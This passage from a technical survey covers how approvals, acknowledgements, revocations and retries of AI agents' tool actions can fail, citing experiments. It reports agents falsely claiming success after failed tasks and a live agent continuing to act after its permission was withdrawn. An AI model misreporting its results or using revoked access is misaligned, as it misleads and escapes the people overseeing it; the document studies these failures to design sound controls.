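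*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from a security company in Chengdu, describes a stricter design based on an *execution grant*, which is permission to carry out one exact action once. Every relevant value must be final before the decision, so "pay one of these three suppliers" would not qualify. When a program tries to use the grant, the request, policy versions, evidence and surrounding context must match those used in the decision. The rules must still permit the action, and the grant must not have expired or been revoked.

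The specification also requires the recheck, the use of the grant and the protected change to happen as one indivisible step, which rules out the one-second gap in the Hartmann example. In each of 100 trials, Wu and colleagues made 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant. Exactly one attempt succeeded each time, and it produced one test effect. In another 100 trials, one process tried to revoke a grant while another tried to use it, and every trial ended in a valid state. These results show that the rules can work together. But the grants and effects were all in the memory of a small reference program, so the tests provide little evidence about a payment service that keeps its own records and may fail partway through a transfer.

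*A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (Gerlach and Fischer, 2026) describes a gateway that rejects proposals based on outdated device data. An agent uses the gateway to propose changes to medical devices, such as setting the oxygen concentration on a ventilator. Each proposal includes the device, the operation, its parameters, the policy version, the version of the device's state, a hash of that state and an expiry time. When Gerlach and Fischer tied a proposal to version 1 of the state and then updated the state to version 2, the gateway rejected the proposal. The gateway also repeats its checks when someone tries to approve a proposal, and the approver cannot force an outdated one through.

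This is close to what the Hartmann approval needed, because the gateway rejected an unchanged proposal when conditions had changed. But the researchers used simulated devices and scripted updates, and the gateway never carries out an action, even after approval. The test therefore could not show whether the state might change between the final check and a real device's response. Readings on a real patient monitor change constantly, so designers would also have to decide which changes should invalidate a proposal. A new heart-rate reading might matter for some settings but not others.

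### Payment codes as a precedent

Since September 2019, the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2018/389 has required banks in the European Union to use a form of binding for many online payments. When a customer has to prove their identity to authorize such a payment, the authentication code must be specific to the amount and the payee. The bank must tell the customer both, and changing either one invalidates the code. The bank may accept the code only once.

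If a customer authorizes a payment of €1,200 to Hartmann and a malicious program changes the amount to €12,000 or replaces the payee, the bank must reject the code, even though it came from the right customer. A simple login code would not offer this protection because it would show who the customer was but not what they had agreed to. The rule shows that binding can work at scale when everyone agrees on a few important fields.

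Agents' actions are harder to reduce to a few fields than payments are, and even the payment rule is less strict when customers approve several payments together. The code for a batch has to match the total amount and the list of payees, neither of which would change if a program swapped the amounts due to two suppliers in the batch. An accounts department that wants to approve thirty invoices as one plan would therefore need to bind each amount to its supplier.

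The payment rule also sets stricter requirements than many agent systems do for what the customer must be told. According to *Approve What, Exactly?*, every framework in the comparison that handles structured arguments lets the developer decide how to display them. A faulty prompt could show invoice 4171 while the program calculated the hash for 4711. The binding would then ensure that the system carried out the request for invoice 4711, which the person had not meant to approve. To prevent this, the program should generate the prompt from the same canonical request that it hashes.

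### What a bound approval leaves open

If the binding is reliable, the sender can know that the request submitted for execution is the one the approver accepted, that the recorded facts still held, and that nobody had already used the approval. This applies only to calls that go through the check. Wu and colleagues assume that the deployment has no other routes, but an agent with its own database password could bypass the check.

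Binding does not show what the backend did with the request. Wu and colleagues state that successful use of a grant does not show that the action finished correctly. The database might reject the change to invoice 4711, or it might make the change and then run the trigger that writes an unapproved notification. The record of a used approval does not show which of these happened. Agenra, for example, uses up the permit before the tool runs, so the permit's status is the same whether the tool succeeds or fails.

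## What an acknowledgement tells the sender

After the gateway checks a bound approval and passes on the call for invoice 4711, the sender's next evidence is usually an acknowledgement. Saltzer and colleagues considered delivery acknowledgements perhaps the oldest and best-known case of the end-to-end argument. Their example was the ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the internet, which sent back a packet called "Request For Next Message" whenever it delivered a message. The packet helped control congestion, because the network originally refused another message for the same destination until the packet came back.

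These packets were of little use to applications because they didn't show whether the receiving computer had acted on the message. A lot could go wrong between delivery and action, and only the application at the far end could report the outcome, by replying "I did it" or "I didn't".

The 1984 paper also considers a receiving computer that, when it accepts a message, takes responsibility for making sure that the application acts on it. An acknowledgement from such a computer would sometimes be enough, but it might not be if the application could refuse the request, or if the action should go ahead only when related actions on other computers succeed. Both could apply to invoice 4711. The database might reject the change because another user has locked the record, and the accounts department might want the invoice marked as paid only if the bank has made the payment.

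### Acceptance on the web, in email and in TCP

HTTP, the protocol that browsers and many agent tools use to send requests, has a status code, 202 "Accepted", for work that a server has accepted but not finished. The current standard, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, eds., 2022), describes this response as "intentionally noncommittal". Under its definition, which the reference page *2××* reproduces, the server might never act on the request, because something may rule it out when the server comes to process it.

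The HTTP 202 status code lets a server accept a request that another program will process, perhaps one that runs once a day, without keeping the connection open until the job is done. HTTP has no way to send a second status code later, so the response should point to a place where the sender can check progress. If a server answered 202 at 9:40 and the database rejected the change to invoice 4711 at midnight, the sender would have to check back to find out.

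The internet's standard format for email delivery reports makes a similar distinction. "Delivered" means that the message reached the recipient's address, but it is not evidence that anyone has read it. "Relayed" means that a mail server passed the message to a system that takes no responsibility for confirming successful delivery, so the sender may hear nothing more.

In TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, an acknowledgement can come from a machine other than the receiver. The sending computer keeps a copy of its data until it gets an acknowledgement, and on a satellite link the wait can slow the transfer. Some proxies therefore acknowledge the data on the receiver's behalf and take over the job of forwarding it. RFC 3135, an Internet engineering document from 2001, describes these proxies. If such a proxy crashes before it forwards the data, the sending computer may already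 have discarded its copy.

An early acknowledgement is useful because it lets the sender stop waiting. The ARPANET could accept the next message, a browser can close its connection, and a computer can free some memory. It causes problems when a person or an agent also takes it as a reason not to check whether the action was carried out as intended.

### Tool results in the Model Context Protocol

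In the July 2026 version of MCP, a tool server's reply contains the tool's output and two fields that could easily be mistaken for confirmation that an action succeeded. One is resultType, which Model Context Protocol (2026) requires in every result. Its value is "complete" for an ordinary result and "input_required" if the server needs more information first. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool rejects a departure date because it is in the past, and the result is still "complete". So "complete" means that the server has finished its reply, whether or not the tool did what the agent asked.

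The other field, isError, is true if the tool reports a failure, such as an invalid value or a broken business rule. Problems with the request itself, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, produce a different kind of message. Model Context Protocol's *Errors* describes a tool error as a "successful JSON-RPC result" (JSON-RPC is the message format MCP uses). A company that counted successful messages in its logs would therefore include failed invoice updates.

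When isError is false, the tool has reported no failure, but what that shows depends on how the tool is implemented. One invoice tool might reply only after the database has stored the change, while another might queue the change and reply immediately. Both could return "Invoice 4711 updated" with isError set to false, and the agent could not tell which kind of tool it had called.

A tool can also declare a format for its output, and the client should check replies against it. This would catch a reply with no invoice status. But a reply with the status "paid" would pass even if the invoice was still pending in the database, because the client compares the reply only with the declared format.

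### Tasks that continue after the reply

Some tools take too long to answer in a single exchange. An official MCP extension, described in Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, lets the server reply with a task identifier, which the client uses to check the task's status periodically. The server must store the task durably before returning the identifier. This is a firmer commitment than an HTTP 202 response because the sender at least knows that the server has a record of the request.

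A task's final status is "completed" if the tool returned any result, even one with isError set to true. The "failed" status covers only protocol errors. If the database refused to change invoice 4711 because the record was locked, the task could still finish as "completed", and the client would find the refusal only by reading the result.

The acknowledgement of a cancellation is even weaker, because the server must acknowledge the request but does not have to stop the work. It returns an empty result with the resultType "complete", even if the task is still running. The extension also lets the client delete everything it has stored about the task as soon as it requests cancellation. A person who tried to cancel a payment this way could lose track of it before it went through.

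Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for agents that hand work to other agents, which may belong to different companies. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows an agent that receives a request to answer it directly or to return a task and keep working after the reply. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for version 1 of the standard, includes a setting that lets the sender get a reply as soon as the task exists. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* lists "submitted" as the state of a task that has been successfully submitted and acknowledged, and "working" as the state of a task the agent is processing, so neither state is evidence that the task has had an effect.

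In A2A, "completed" is a final state, and a completed task accepts no more messages. But A2A is designed so that agents can cooperate without exposing their plans, memory or tools to one another. If the accounts agent asked a supplier's agent to correct an invoice, it would be told that the work was finished but couldn't see the underlying database. A2A handles cancellation somewhat better than the MCP extension. Neither guarantees that cancelling will work, but A2A's reply contains the task's updated state.

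### Six stages of a revocation

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) is a conference paper by two independent researchers and a university academic. It studies *revocation*, which means withdrawing permission that an agent already has, and how large the gap can be between acknowledging a revocation and the revocation taking effect.

Suppose the accounts department withdraws its agent's permission to update invoices at 9:20. Each gateway keeps its own copy of the permission so that it doesn't have to ask a central server about every call. Any gateway the withdrawal doesn't reach will keep allowing the agent's calls. Liu and colleagues divide the withdrawal process into six stages, C0 to C5. The right-hand column below gives an example of what could still go wrong after each stage.

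| Stage | What has happened | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C0, committed | The central server has recorded the withdrawal | Nobody sends a notice of it |
| C1, queued | The server has stored a signed notice for sending | The notice never arrives |
| C2, acknowledged | A receiver has acknowledged the notice | The receiver loses it |
| C3, persisted | The receiver has verified and stored the notice | The receiver fails to pass it to a gateway |
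| C4, enforced | Every gateway has stored an instruction to deny the calls and issued a receipt | A faulty gateway lets a call through anyway |
| C5, prevented | No forbidden effect has occurred through any of the gateways during a stated period | A call succeeds later, or through a gateway that nobody listed |

For a permission *e*, a set of gateways *G*(*e*) and an observation period *W*, they define a complete revocation as

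Complete(*e*, *W*) = C0(*e*) and, for every gateway *g* in *G*(*e*), both C4(*g*, *e*) and C5(*g*, *e*, *W*).

The definition omits C1, C2 and C3 because they record only progress towards enforcement. Evidence for C5 has to come from where effects occur, independently of the gateway's response. For the accounts agent, that would mean checking the invoice database rather than the gateway's log of refused calls.

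Some standards already allow for part of this gap. Liu and colleagues note that, under the standard for revoking access tokens in OAuth, a widely used authorization system, a revocation may reach some servers later than others. A newer draft, *Global Token Revocation*, distinguishes a successful request from a completed revocation and offers an optional notice of completion. But that notice concerns the server that issued the tokens and does not require evidence from each gateway.

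### Two executions with the same evidence

Liu and colleagues compare two possible executions to prove that no rule can reliably recognise a complete revocation from evidence that stops at C3.

In execution *x*, every gateway stores the instruction to deny and refuses all the calls in question. In execution *y*, a receiver stores the notice but fails to pass it to one gateway. That gateway keeps its old copy of the permission and allows a call, which leaves a forbidden effect. The failure in *y* happens after C3, so the evidence up to C3 is the same in both executions.

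Let *E* be that evidence and *D* any rule that turns evidence into a verdict. Since *E*(*x*) = *E*(*y*), it follows that

*D*(*E*(*x*)) = *D*(*E*(*y*)).

The verdict "complete" is wrong for *y*, and "not complete" is wrong for *x*, which succeeded. As with the mistyped invoice number, a more capable model would not help, because the input lacks the information needed to decide.

The proof's conclusion can be avoided in two ways, both of which require stronger assumptions about the system. One is a guaranteed time limit on delivery. If every stored notice were certain to reach its gateways within a minute, the sender could wait a minute after C3 and be sure the notice had arrived. The other is for gateways to fail closed, refusing calls when they cannot confirm that a permission is still valid.

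Failing closed can block legitimate calls. Liu and colleagues simulated ten ways of distributing revocations to 1,000 gateways, with 20% of deliveries suppressed. When gateways checked each permission at the time of the call and refused on any error, availability for legitimate calls fell by 20%. This design also needed 600 messages per gateway, compared with about eight for one that sent out notices and repaired missed deliveries. The simulation used simplified models rather than real products, so these figures are useful mainly for comparing the designs.

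### Revocations that arrived but did not take effect

The main experiment ran on 16 cloud servers. One ran Keycloak, an open-source program for managing identities and permissions, which issued the revocations. Two receivers each passed notices on to four of the eight gateways. The gateways sat in front of a file service and a database, and the researchers counted effects by examining the files and database rows directly.

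In each round, the researchers withdrew the agent's permission and then replayed the same 225 calls. Under normal delivery, all eight gateways received the notice. To create the fault, the researchers blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways but left everything else working. They then restored the connection and tried again. They repeated this procedure in 30 experimental blocks, alternating which condition came first, and later repeated them all on a second set of 16 servers.

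With the fault in place, the affected receiver still answered HTTP 202 and stored the notice, so the evidence was in order up to C3. But its four gateways allowed all 112 calls assigned to them, and each call left a file or a database row. The other four gateways refused all their calls. The results were identical in every block on both sets of servers. When the researchers removed the fault, every gateway refused every call, which strongly suggests that the blocked connection caused the failures.

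The fault therefore let through 112 of 225 calls, or 49.78%. Liu and colleagues set this percentage before the experiment, when they assigned 112 calls to the receiver they planned to cut off. If they had assigned it 20 calls, the same fault would have let through 20. The experiment shows what happens after this kind of failure, but not how often companies experience one. Repeating the experiment 60 times shows that the result is reproducible, but doesn't make it more representative.

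The replayed calls were also simpler than real work. The researchers took the calls' identities from an earlier test with agents but had not kept the original arguments, so each call only created a file or added a row. Two smaller experiments came closer to how agents work or used different software.

| Experiment | Condition | Calls allowed after revocation | Lasting effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 servers, 30 blocks, same result on both sets | Normal | 0 of 6,750 | 0 |
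| | Fault | 3,360 of 6,750 | 3,360 |
| | Fault removed | 0 of 6,750 | 0 |
| Different policy software, one server | Normal | 0 of 225 | 0 |
| | Fault | 112 of 225 | 112 |
| | Fault removed | 0 of 225 | 0 |
| Live agent | Normal | 0 of 31 | 0 |
| | Fault | 344 of 344 | 145 |
| | Fault removed | 0 of 8 | 0 |

The second experiment used Open Policy Agent, an independent program for enforcing rules, to test whether the problem came from the researchers' own gateway code. It again produced 112 effects because the fault affected the checks on file calls, and 112 of the 225 calls involved files. The matching count therefore adds no evidence about how common such failures are.

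In the third experiment, an agent running GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, chose its own actions on ten tasks involving files or a database. After the agent's first tool call finished, but before it received the result, the researchers withdrew its permission and waited until both receivers had the notice. The agent could then retry a call, switch tools or stop.

Under normal delivery, 17 of 20 runs made a total of 31 further calls, and the gateways refused them all. Under the fault, 18 of 20 runs made a total of 344 further calls, and all of them went through. The totals differ so much partly because an agent that keeps getting refusals has less to do, so their ratio does not measure how much harm the fault caused. The share of calls refused, which fell from 100% to zero under the fault, is the comparison that matters.

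The 344 allowed calls produced 145 effects, in 16 of the 20 runs, so permission for a call didn't guarantee a change, presumably because some calls only read data and others failed. The agent passed the benchmark's success test in only four of the 60 runs in the main comparison, which included runs where it kept its permission. The experiment is good evidence that a live agent will use permission that should have disappeared, but it provides little evidence about agents that are better at their work.

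### When an acknowledgement prevents repair

An early acknowledgement can also make a failure harder to repair. Keycloak can either send each notice to a receiver (push) or hold notices until the receiver requests them (poll). Liu and colleagues found that both methods worked when the rest of the path worked.

They then tested a receiver that acknowledged a pushed notice but did not pass it to its gateway. Keycloak correctly recorded the notice as delivered, while the gateway allowed all 225 calls. Polling could not have recovered the notice, because Keycloak stopped holding it for delivery once the receiver acknowledged it.

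Liu and colleagues suggest that the sender could keep the notice pending until the gateways confirm enforcement, a missing gateway receipt could trigger another attempt, or gateways could read the notices from an independent source. In their simulation, with 20% of deliveries suppressed, push with an independent repair path wrongly allowed 0.9 calls per gateway, compared with 50.5 when gateways regularly polled a log. With 50% suppressed, the repair design still wrongly allowed few calls, but it needed 9.5 messages per gateway, above the researchers' preset limit of 8.1.

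### When to declare a revocation complete

To apply their definition, Liu and colleagues wrote a program that collects the evidence from each stage. Someone must first give it a fixed list of gateways, a fixed list of calls and an observation period. It reports the revocation as complete only when the period has ended, every gateway has issued a receipt, and the evidence shows that the gateways refused every call and no effect followed. Otherwise it reports partial enforcement, a violation or an *indeterminate outcome*, in which the evidence cannot show whether an effect occurred. A late receipt cannot cancel a violation, because refusing calls from 9:45 does not undo an effect that occurred at 9:40.

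The researchers compared this program with two simpler rules on eight of their test cases. The correct verdict was "complete" for only one of the eight.

- The rule that stopped at C3, when a receiver had stored the notice, declared all eight cases complete, so seven of its verdicts were false.
- The rule that stopped at C4, when every gateway had issued a receipt, made five false declarations.
- The full program declared only the right case complete and made no false declarations.

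Three of the five errors at C4 were more serious because the evidence showed a violation. In the other two, the observation period had not ended or evidence about effects was missing, so the declaration was premature but the revocation might still have worked.

The program's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because Liu and colleagues wrote the cases and the expected verdicts to test this program. On these eight cases, the C3 rule did no better than a rule that always returned "complete". The comparison shows how each rule goes wrong, but different cases would give different totals.

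The program also assumes that the records for C0 to C2 are accurate. Its verdict depends on the receipts and effect records it receives being accurate too, which signing alone does not guarantee. On one machine, reaching a verdict took only milliseconds, but storing the evidence took 3.8 seconds for receipts from 1,024 gateways and 10.2 seconds for the effect records of 10,000 calls.

### From revocations to approved actions

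The proof about identical evidence also applies to approved actions, even though they are meant to produce an effect and revocations are meant to prevent effects. The proof requires only that a failure can occur after the last piece of evidence and leave no trace in it.

A gateway might store the call for invoice 4711 and return HTTP 202. The tool server might then mark the invoice as paid, or it might crash before sending the command. The sender gets the same acknowledgement in both cases, so it can't tell from the acknowledgement alone whether the invoice was marked as paid. The same is true if a tool replies as soon as it has queued the change. A reply sent only after the database has stored the change is better evidence, but the sender has to know that the tool works this way.

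The definition of completion for a revocation does not carry over to an approved action. To establish that a revocation worked, someone has to show that nothing forbidden happened through any gateway during the whole period, so one overlooked gateway could undermine the verdict. For an approved action, one reliable check of the record for invoice 4711 can show that its status is "paid", however many gateways the company has. But the sender also wants the action to have no other effects, such as the notification written by the trigger. Checking for those is more like checking a revocation, and someone has to decide in advance where they might appear and how long to keep looking.

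Failing closed doesn't carry over from revocations to approved actions either. A gateway that refuses calls when it loses contact does what a revocation is meant to do, but it leaves an approved invoice unpaid, and no default setting can make the intended effect happen. A guaranteed time limit would help with both. If a tool server were certain to carry out every stored request within a minute, its acknowledgement would be much more informative. Such a server would be similar to the receiving computer in the 1984 paper that takes responsibility for a message, and it would have the same weakness if the database can refuse the request.

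The consequences of a mistaken verdict also depend on the action and the mistake. If the accounts department wrongly believes a revocation is complete, its agent can keep changing invoices. If it wrongly believes an approved payment is complete, a supplier goes unpaid. If it wrongly believes the payment failed, it may pay twice, and this risk is greatest when no reply arrives.

The experiments apply most directly when a company withdraws an approval before anyone has used it. Suppose it blocks Hartmann at 9:20 and sends every gateway a notice to cancel pending approvals for that supplier. A 202 response at 9:21 would not show that the gateway handling the call at 9:40 had received the cancellation. That gateway could instead check the supplier's current record just before submitting the call. It would then not depend on the notice, but every call would need an extra query and would have to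 wait or fail if the supplier database was unavailable.

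## Lost replies, retries and duplicate actions

Suppose the accounts agent asks a gateway to pay Hartmann €1,200, and the gateway forwards the request to a payment service. Thirty seconds pass without a reply, and the agent's software reports a timeout. An HTTP 202 response would at least have shown that a server had accepted the request, but a timeout shows only that no reply arrived before a deadline. Any of the following could have happened:

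- The request never reached the payment service, so no money moved and none will.
- The service made the payment, but its reply went missing on the way back.
- The service is still working on the request and will make the payment after the agent has stopped waiting.

The agent gets the same timeout in every case. The gateway's log may help, because the gateway may have received a reply that never reached the agent. But the gateway can also time out while waiting for the payment service, and then it has no better evidence than the agent does.

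*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), a preprint by a single Microsoft researcher, tested whether agents could tell if a timed-out request had taken effect. In pairs of simulations that differed only in whether it had, the agent took the same next step 87% of the time. In pairs of identical simulations, it did so 82% of the time, so the timeout had not revealed the difference.

Looking up the payment can show that it went through. But if the lookup finds nothing, the request may have been lost or may still be running.

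### The two generals problem

A thought experiment called the two generals problem shows why sending more messages cannot remove all of this uncertainty. Two armies on opposite sides of a city will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone. Their generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

The eastern general sends the message "attack at dawn". He can't risk attacking until he knows it arrived, so the western general sends a confirmation. But she can't risk attacking until she knows her confirmation arrived, so he has to confirm that too, and then he needs to know whether his second message arrived.

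A longer exchange doesn't help. Suppose some plan with a finite number of messages guaranteed a joint attack, and take the plan that uses the fewest. Whoever sends the last message gets no answer, so that general must attack without knowing whether it arrived. The plan has to work even if the enemy captures the last messenger, so the other general must also attack without the message. The generals could therefore leave it out, which contradicts the assumption that no shorter plan works. A plan with no messages also fails, because the generals would never have agreed on a time.

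The argument implies that two parties communicating over an unreliable network cannot both be certain that they will act together. For example, a bank might refuse to pay at noon unless it is certain that Hartmann's warehouse will release the goods then, while the warehouse refuses to release them unless it is certain that the bank will pay. No exchange of messages can give both of them that certainty.

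An ordinary payment doesn't require this. The payment service can pay Hartmann without knowing whether the agent will ever find out. If one reply gets through, or a query the next morning finds the payment, the agent knows that the money moved. The service doesn't need to know that the agent knows. The network can't guarantee the agent an answer by any particular deadline, but the answer can still arrive later.

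### Sending once or sending until a reply arrives

If the sender never retries, execution is *at-most-once*, so Hartmann receives one payment or none. If the sender retries until it gets an acknowledgement, and some attempt eventually gets through, execution is *at-least-once*, so Hartmann is paid, but perhaps twice. To get exactly one payment, the sender can keep retrying while the service makes the operation *idempotent*, meaning that repeated requests have only one effect.

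Some actions are partly idempotent. Setting invoice 4711 to *paid* twice leaves it paid, although the database trigger might write a second notification. A request to change the invoice *from pending to paid* is safer because the database can reject the second attempt once the invoice is no longer pending. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, a single-author preprint, Xu (2026) tested requests by deliberately losing or delaying replies. Software with no duplicate protection added a new alert twice in every trial, but it made a status change that depended on the earlier status only once, because the target rejected the repeat.

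A payment usually lacks this protection. The company might owe Hartmann €1,200 on each of two invoices, so two identical payment requests aren't necessarily a mistake. The payment service needs a way to distinguish a retry from a new payment.

### How an idempotency key works

An *idempotency key* is a unique value that identifies one intended action, however many times the sender requests it. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) proposes a standard way to send such a key on the web. The draft is still unfinished, but payment companies including Stripe and Adyen already use a header with this name. For the Hartmann payment, the key would work as follows.

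1. The client, here the agent's software, creates the key before the first attempt. The draft recommends a random identifier. The software should also save the key with the payment details, so that it can use the same one after a crash.
2. The client sends the key with the request, and the gateway passes it on unchanged.
3. The payment service checks whether it has already stored the key. If not, it stores the key and processes the payment. It may also store a fingerprint of the request, such as a checksum.
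4. If no reply comes, the client sends the same request with the same key. If the payment has finished, the service replies accordingly without paying again. If the payment is still running, the service should return the error code 409. If the amount has changed to €12,000, it should return 422, because the key belongs to a different request.
5. The service may eventually delete the key. The draft sets no fixed period, but it requires services to publish their expiry policy. If a service kept keys for 24 hours, a retry two days later would look like a new payment.

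The service has to record the key and the payment together. If it crashed after making the payment but before storing the key, a retry would pay Hartmann again. The draft also warns that a client can't assume a server honours keys unless the server's documentation states that it does.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, a preprint on retry decisions, set out how each choice would turn out in each hidden case. Applied to the Hartmann payment, their analysis gives these totals:

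| What the sender does after the timeout | Original request never ran and never will | Original request still running | Original payment already made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries with the original key | 1 payment | 1 payment | 1 payment |
| Retries with a new key or no key | 1 payment | 2 payments | 2 payments |
| Does not retry | 0 payments | 1 payment | 1 payment |

Only retrying with the original key leads to exactly one payment in every case. All the attempts carry the same key, so at most one can take effect. At least one does, because the sender retries until an acknowledgement arrives.

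### When the key changes

If the agent creates a new key for its second attempt, the payment service receives what looks like a second payment. A gateway can cause the same problem if it attaches a new key to every call it receives. It can safely reuse that key for its own retries, but when the agent times out and calls again, the gateway attaches another key, and Hartmann may get €2,400.

Saltzer and colleagues described this general problem in 1984. A network can discard duplicate messages that it creates itself, but it cannot recognise a request that the application sends again, because the two requests look like different messages. In their example, a remote user gets no response and starts a second login. Only the application can detect that both attempts have the same purpose, so it needs its own way to suppress duplicates, which will also catch any that the network creates.

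A gateway could recognise a retry if the agent's software gave the payment a stable identifier. Comparing the contents of the calls is less reliable. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) calculates a key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a block of time. If a program recalculated such a key for a retry after the next block had begun, it would get a different key. Within a single block, two separate payments of €1,200 with the same details would get the same key, and the service would drop one of them.

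Li measured how changing keys affected duplication in simulations where the original request was still running. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate, but 68% of the 56 retries that followed a first attempt without a key did. In two cases, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries caused duplicates.

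A model may also pick the wrong key when the prompt shows more than one. In the RetryBench tests, Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI models the original key and told them explicitly what it guaranteed. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the original in all 40 decisions when no other key was shown. When the prompt also listed an invalid key as a "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the original in only 10 of 40 decisions, used the invalid key in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19. When the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", Luna chose correctly in 39 of 40. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. The study covered only four invented software tasks, but its results are a good reason for developers to have ordinary software store and reuse the key, so that the model never has to choose one.

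### How agents respond to a missing reply

Li's study is also the most informative measurement of what agents do after timeouts and ambiguous errors. It used six simulated services, including payments, email and support tickets, and inserted faults at chosen calls. A hidden record of every effect showed whether the agent had caused a duplicate. It ran 25,930 episodes with nine models, and most instructions told the agent to perform each action exactly once.

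The main experiment produced these duplicate rates. They exclude GPT-4.1, which completed only part of the tests.

| What happened to the request | What the agent received | Six strongest models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply went missing | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| It took effect, but the server reported an error | Error 500 | 8% | 47% |
| It took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | Timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
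| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

The strongest models rarely caused a duplicate when only the reply was missing, because they checked before they retried. Checking failed when the original request was still running. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a LinkedIn post and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find the new one and published it again. After it had finished the task and reported success, the original post also appeared.

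All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying a slow request still caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them were checking records that lagged behind the service and did not yet show the original request's effect. The duplicate rate was 13% on services that offered no way to check, compared with about 30% on services where agents could look up unprotected actions. Without a lookup, the strongest models usually asked a human operator, who in the simulation could find out what had happened.

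These rates apply only after a fault has occurred, and Li inserted the faults on purpose, so they don't show how often agents make duplicate payments in ordinary use. The bottom row is weak evidence about the models, because an agent that receives a success message has no reason to investigate. Its rate is nearly the same for every model and mostly reflects how many of the simulated actions lacked protection against duplicates.

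The simulated payment service accepted keys, so payments were among the protected actions. For actions that accepted a key, the strongest models caused duplicates in only 1.5% of episodes in which the request took effect but the agent got a timeout or an error. When Li made every service accept keys, agents attached them in 98% of episodes without special prompting. For four models, the duplicate rate fell from 61% to 9% for slow requests and from 74% to 7% for requests the network delivered twice.

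Many software libraries automatically resend a request after a timeout without informing the program that called them. When such retries were added, the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. An agent using such a library might make two payments but receive only one success message.

The agents' reports were little help in finding duplicates. In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes contained a duplicate, and the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them. An accounts department that relied on those reports would usually have had no reason to check whether Hartmann had been paid twice.

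### Querying, retrying or stopping

RetryBench includes a useful rule for deciding when a retry is justified. Let *W* be the set of possible outcomes that fit the evidence. A retry is justified if the original key still protects the request, or if

for every *w* in *W*, Ended(*w*) and NoEffect(*w*).

In every possible outcome, the original attempt must have ended without an effect and be unable to have one later. A timeout does not meet this condition, and neither does an empty search result if the original request might still be running.

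The sender should usually query the payment service before retrying. If the service lists a payment with the right identifier, the sender can stop. If the service confirms that the original attempt failed and cannot resume, a new attempt is safe even without a key. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested a program that checked before each retry. On an invoice task with frequent faults, 20% of runs with the program produced duplicates, compared with 76% of runs in which the agent was told to retry without checking. Because of that instruction, the 76% doesn't measure how agents normally behave. Each figure comes from only 25 runs, but the 20% suggests that checking alone was not enough to prevent duplicates.

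Li proves that checking is not enough unless there is a limit on how long a request can keep running. Suppose a sender's policy always completes a payment within a time *T* after the timeout if the original request has disappeared. The sender must then send a second request within that time. If the original is still running and takes effect after *T*, the sender has the same evidence up to *T*, so it still sends the second request and pays twice. As with revocations, a guaranteed time limit would solve this, because the sender could wait until it had passed, allow for any lag in the records and then check. Without a guarantee, waiting is slow and unreliable. In simulations with delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour before checking led to exactly one effect in 84% of episodes. Using keys raised this to 92%, with an average episode of about one simulated minute.

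If the query doesn't establish whether the action took effect, the sender can retry with the original key, as long as the service honours keys and has not deleted this one. The key makes a retry safe, but the outcome remains unknown until someone retries or queries the service. In Xu's experiment, one version of the software suppressed duplicates but did not query the target after a crash. In 100 crashes that occurred after an action had taken effect, it caused no duplicates but could not establish any of the outcomes. The full version queried the target and established all 100. Xu replayed recorded model outputs on a single machine, so the result concerns the software around an agent and not the agent's decisions.

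When the sender has neither a conclusive answer nor a valid key, the safe response is to stop and mark the outcome as indeterminate. The drawback is that some of these actions will have succeeded. When Xu prevented the full version from saving its evidence, that version left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. For the Hartmann payment, stopping may mean that the supplier waits while someone calls the bank. The accounts department should record the key, the time of the first attempt and the outcome as "unknown", because a colleague who saw "failed" in the log would have good reason to pay again.

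## Checking the lasting result against what was approved

Suppose the accounts agent reports that it has marked invoice 4711 as paid. The sender can look for evidence in four places, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's statement | The agent claims that the invoice is paid | The agent may never have made the change |
| The tool's return value | The tool reported success | The database may not have stored the change |
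| Readback of the invoice record | The database holds the status "paid" | The action may have changed something else |
| Independent observation of every relevant change | The invoice changed and no other observed data did | Changes outside the observed data |

*Readback* means querying the backend after an action to see the resulting state. It matters who runs the query, because if the agent queries the database and reports that the invoice is paid, the sender still has only the agent's statement.

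### The agent's statement

In the workshop paper *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured how often agents report success after a task has failed. Most of the data came from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated customers, such as changing a flight or returning an order. The benchmark scores each run by the final state of the system. Advani examined 9,876 runs by eight families of models, and 1,730 of the runs failed. Advani counted a failed run as a *false success* if the agent's last message claimed that it had completed the action.

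False successes made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks and about 48% in retail tasks. Because most runs succeeded, that was roughly 10% of all airline and retail runs. In telecom tasks, only 3% of failures were false successes. This may be because the simulated customer could check the state independently in those tasks. However, there were only 15 cases, and Advani does not claim to have established the cause.

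Advani found a higher rate in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as sending payments. Agents there record "success" or "fail" in a database, and they recorded "success" in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs. This figure excludes agents that always recorded success and runs that stopped without a verdict. It comes from older models, including GPT-4o, so it is a poor guide to current agents.

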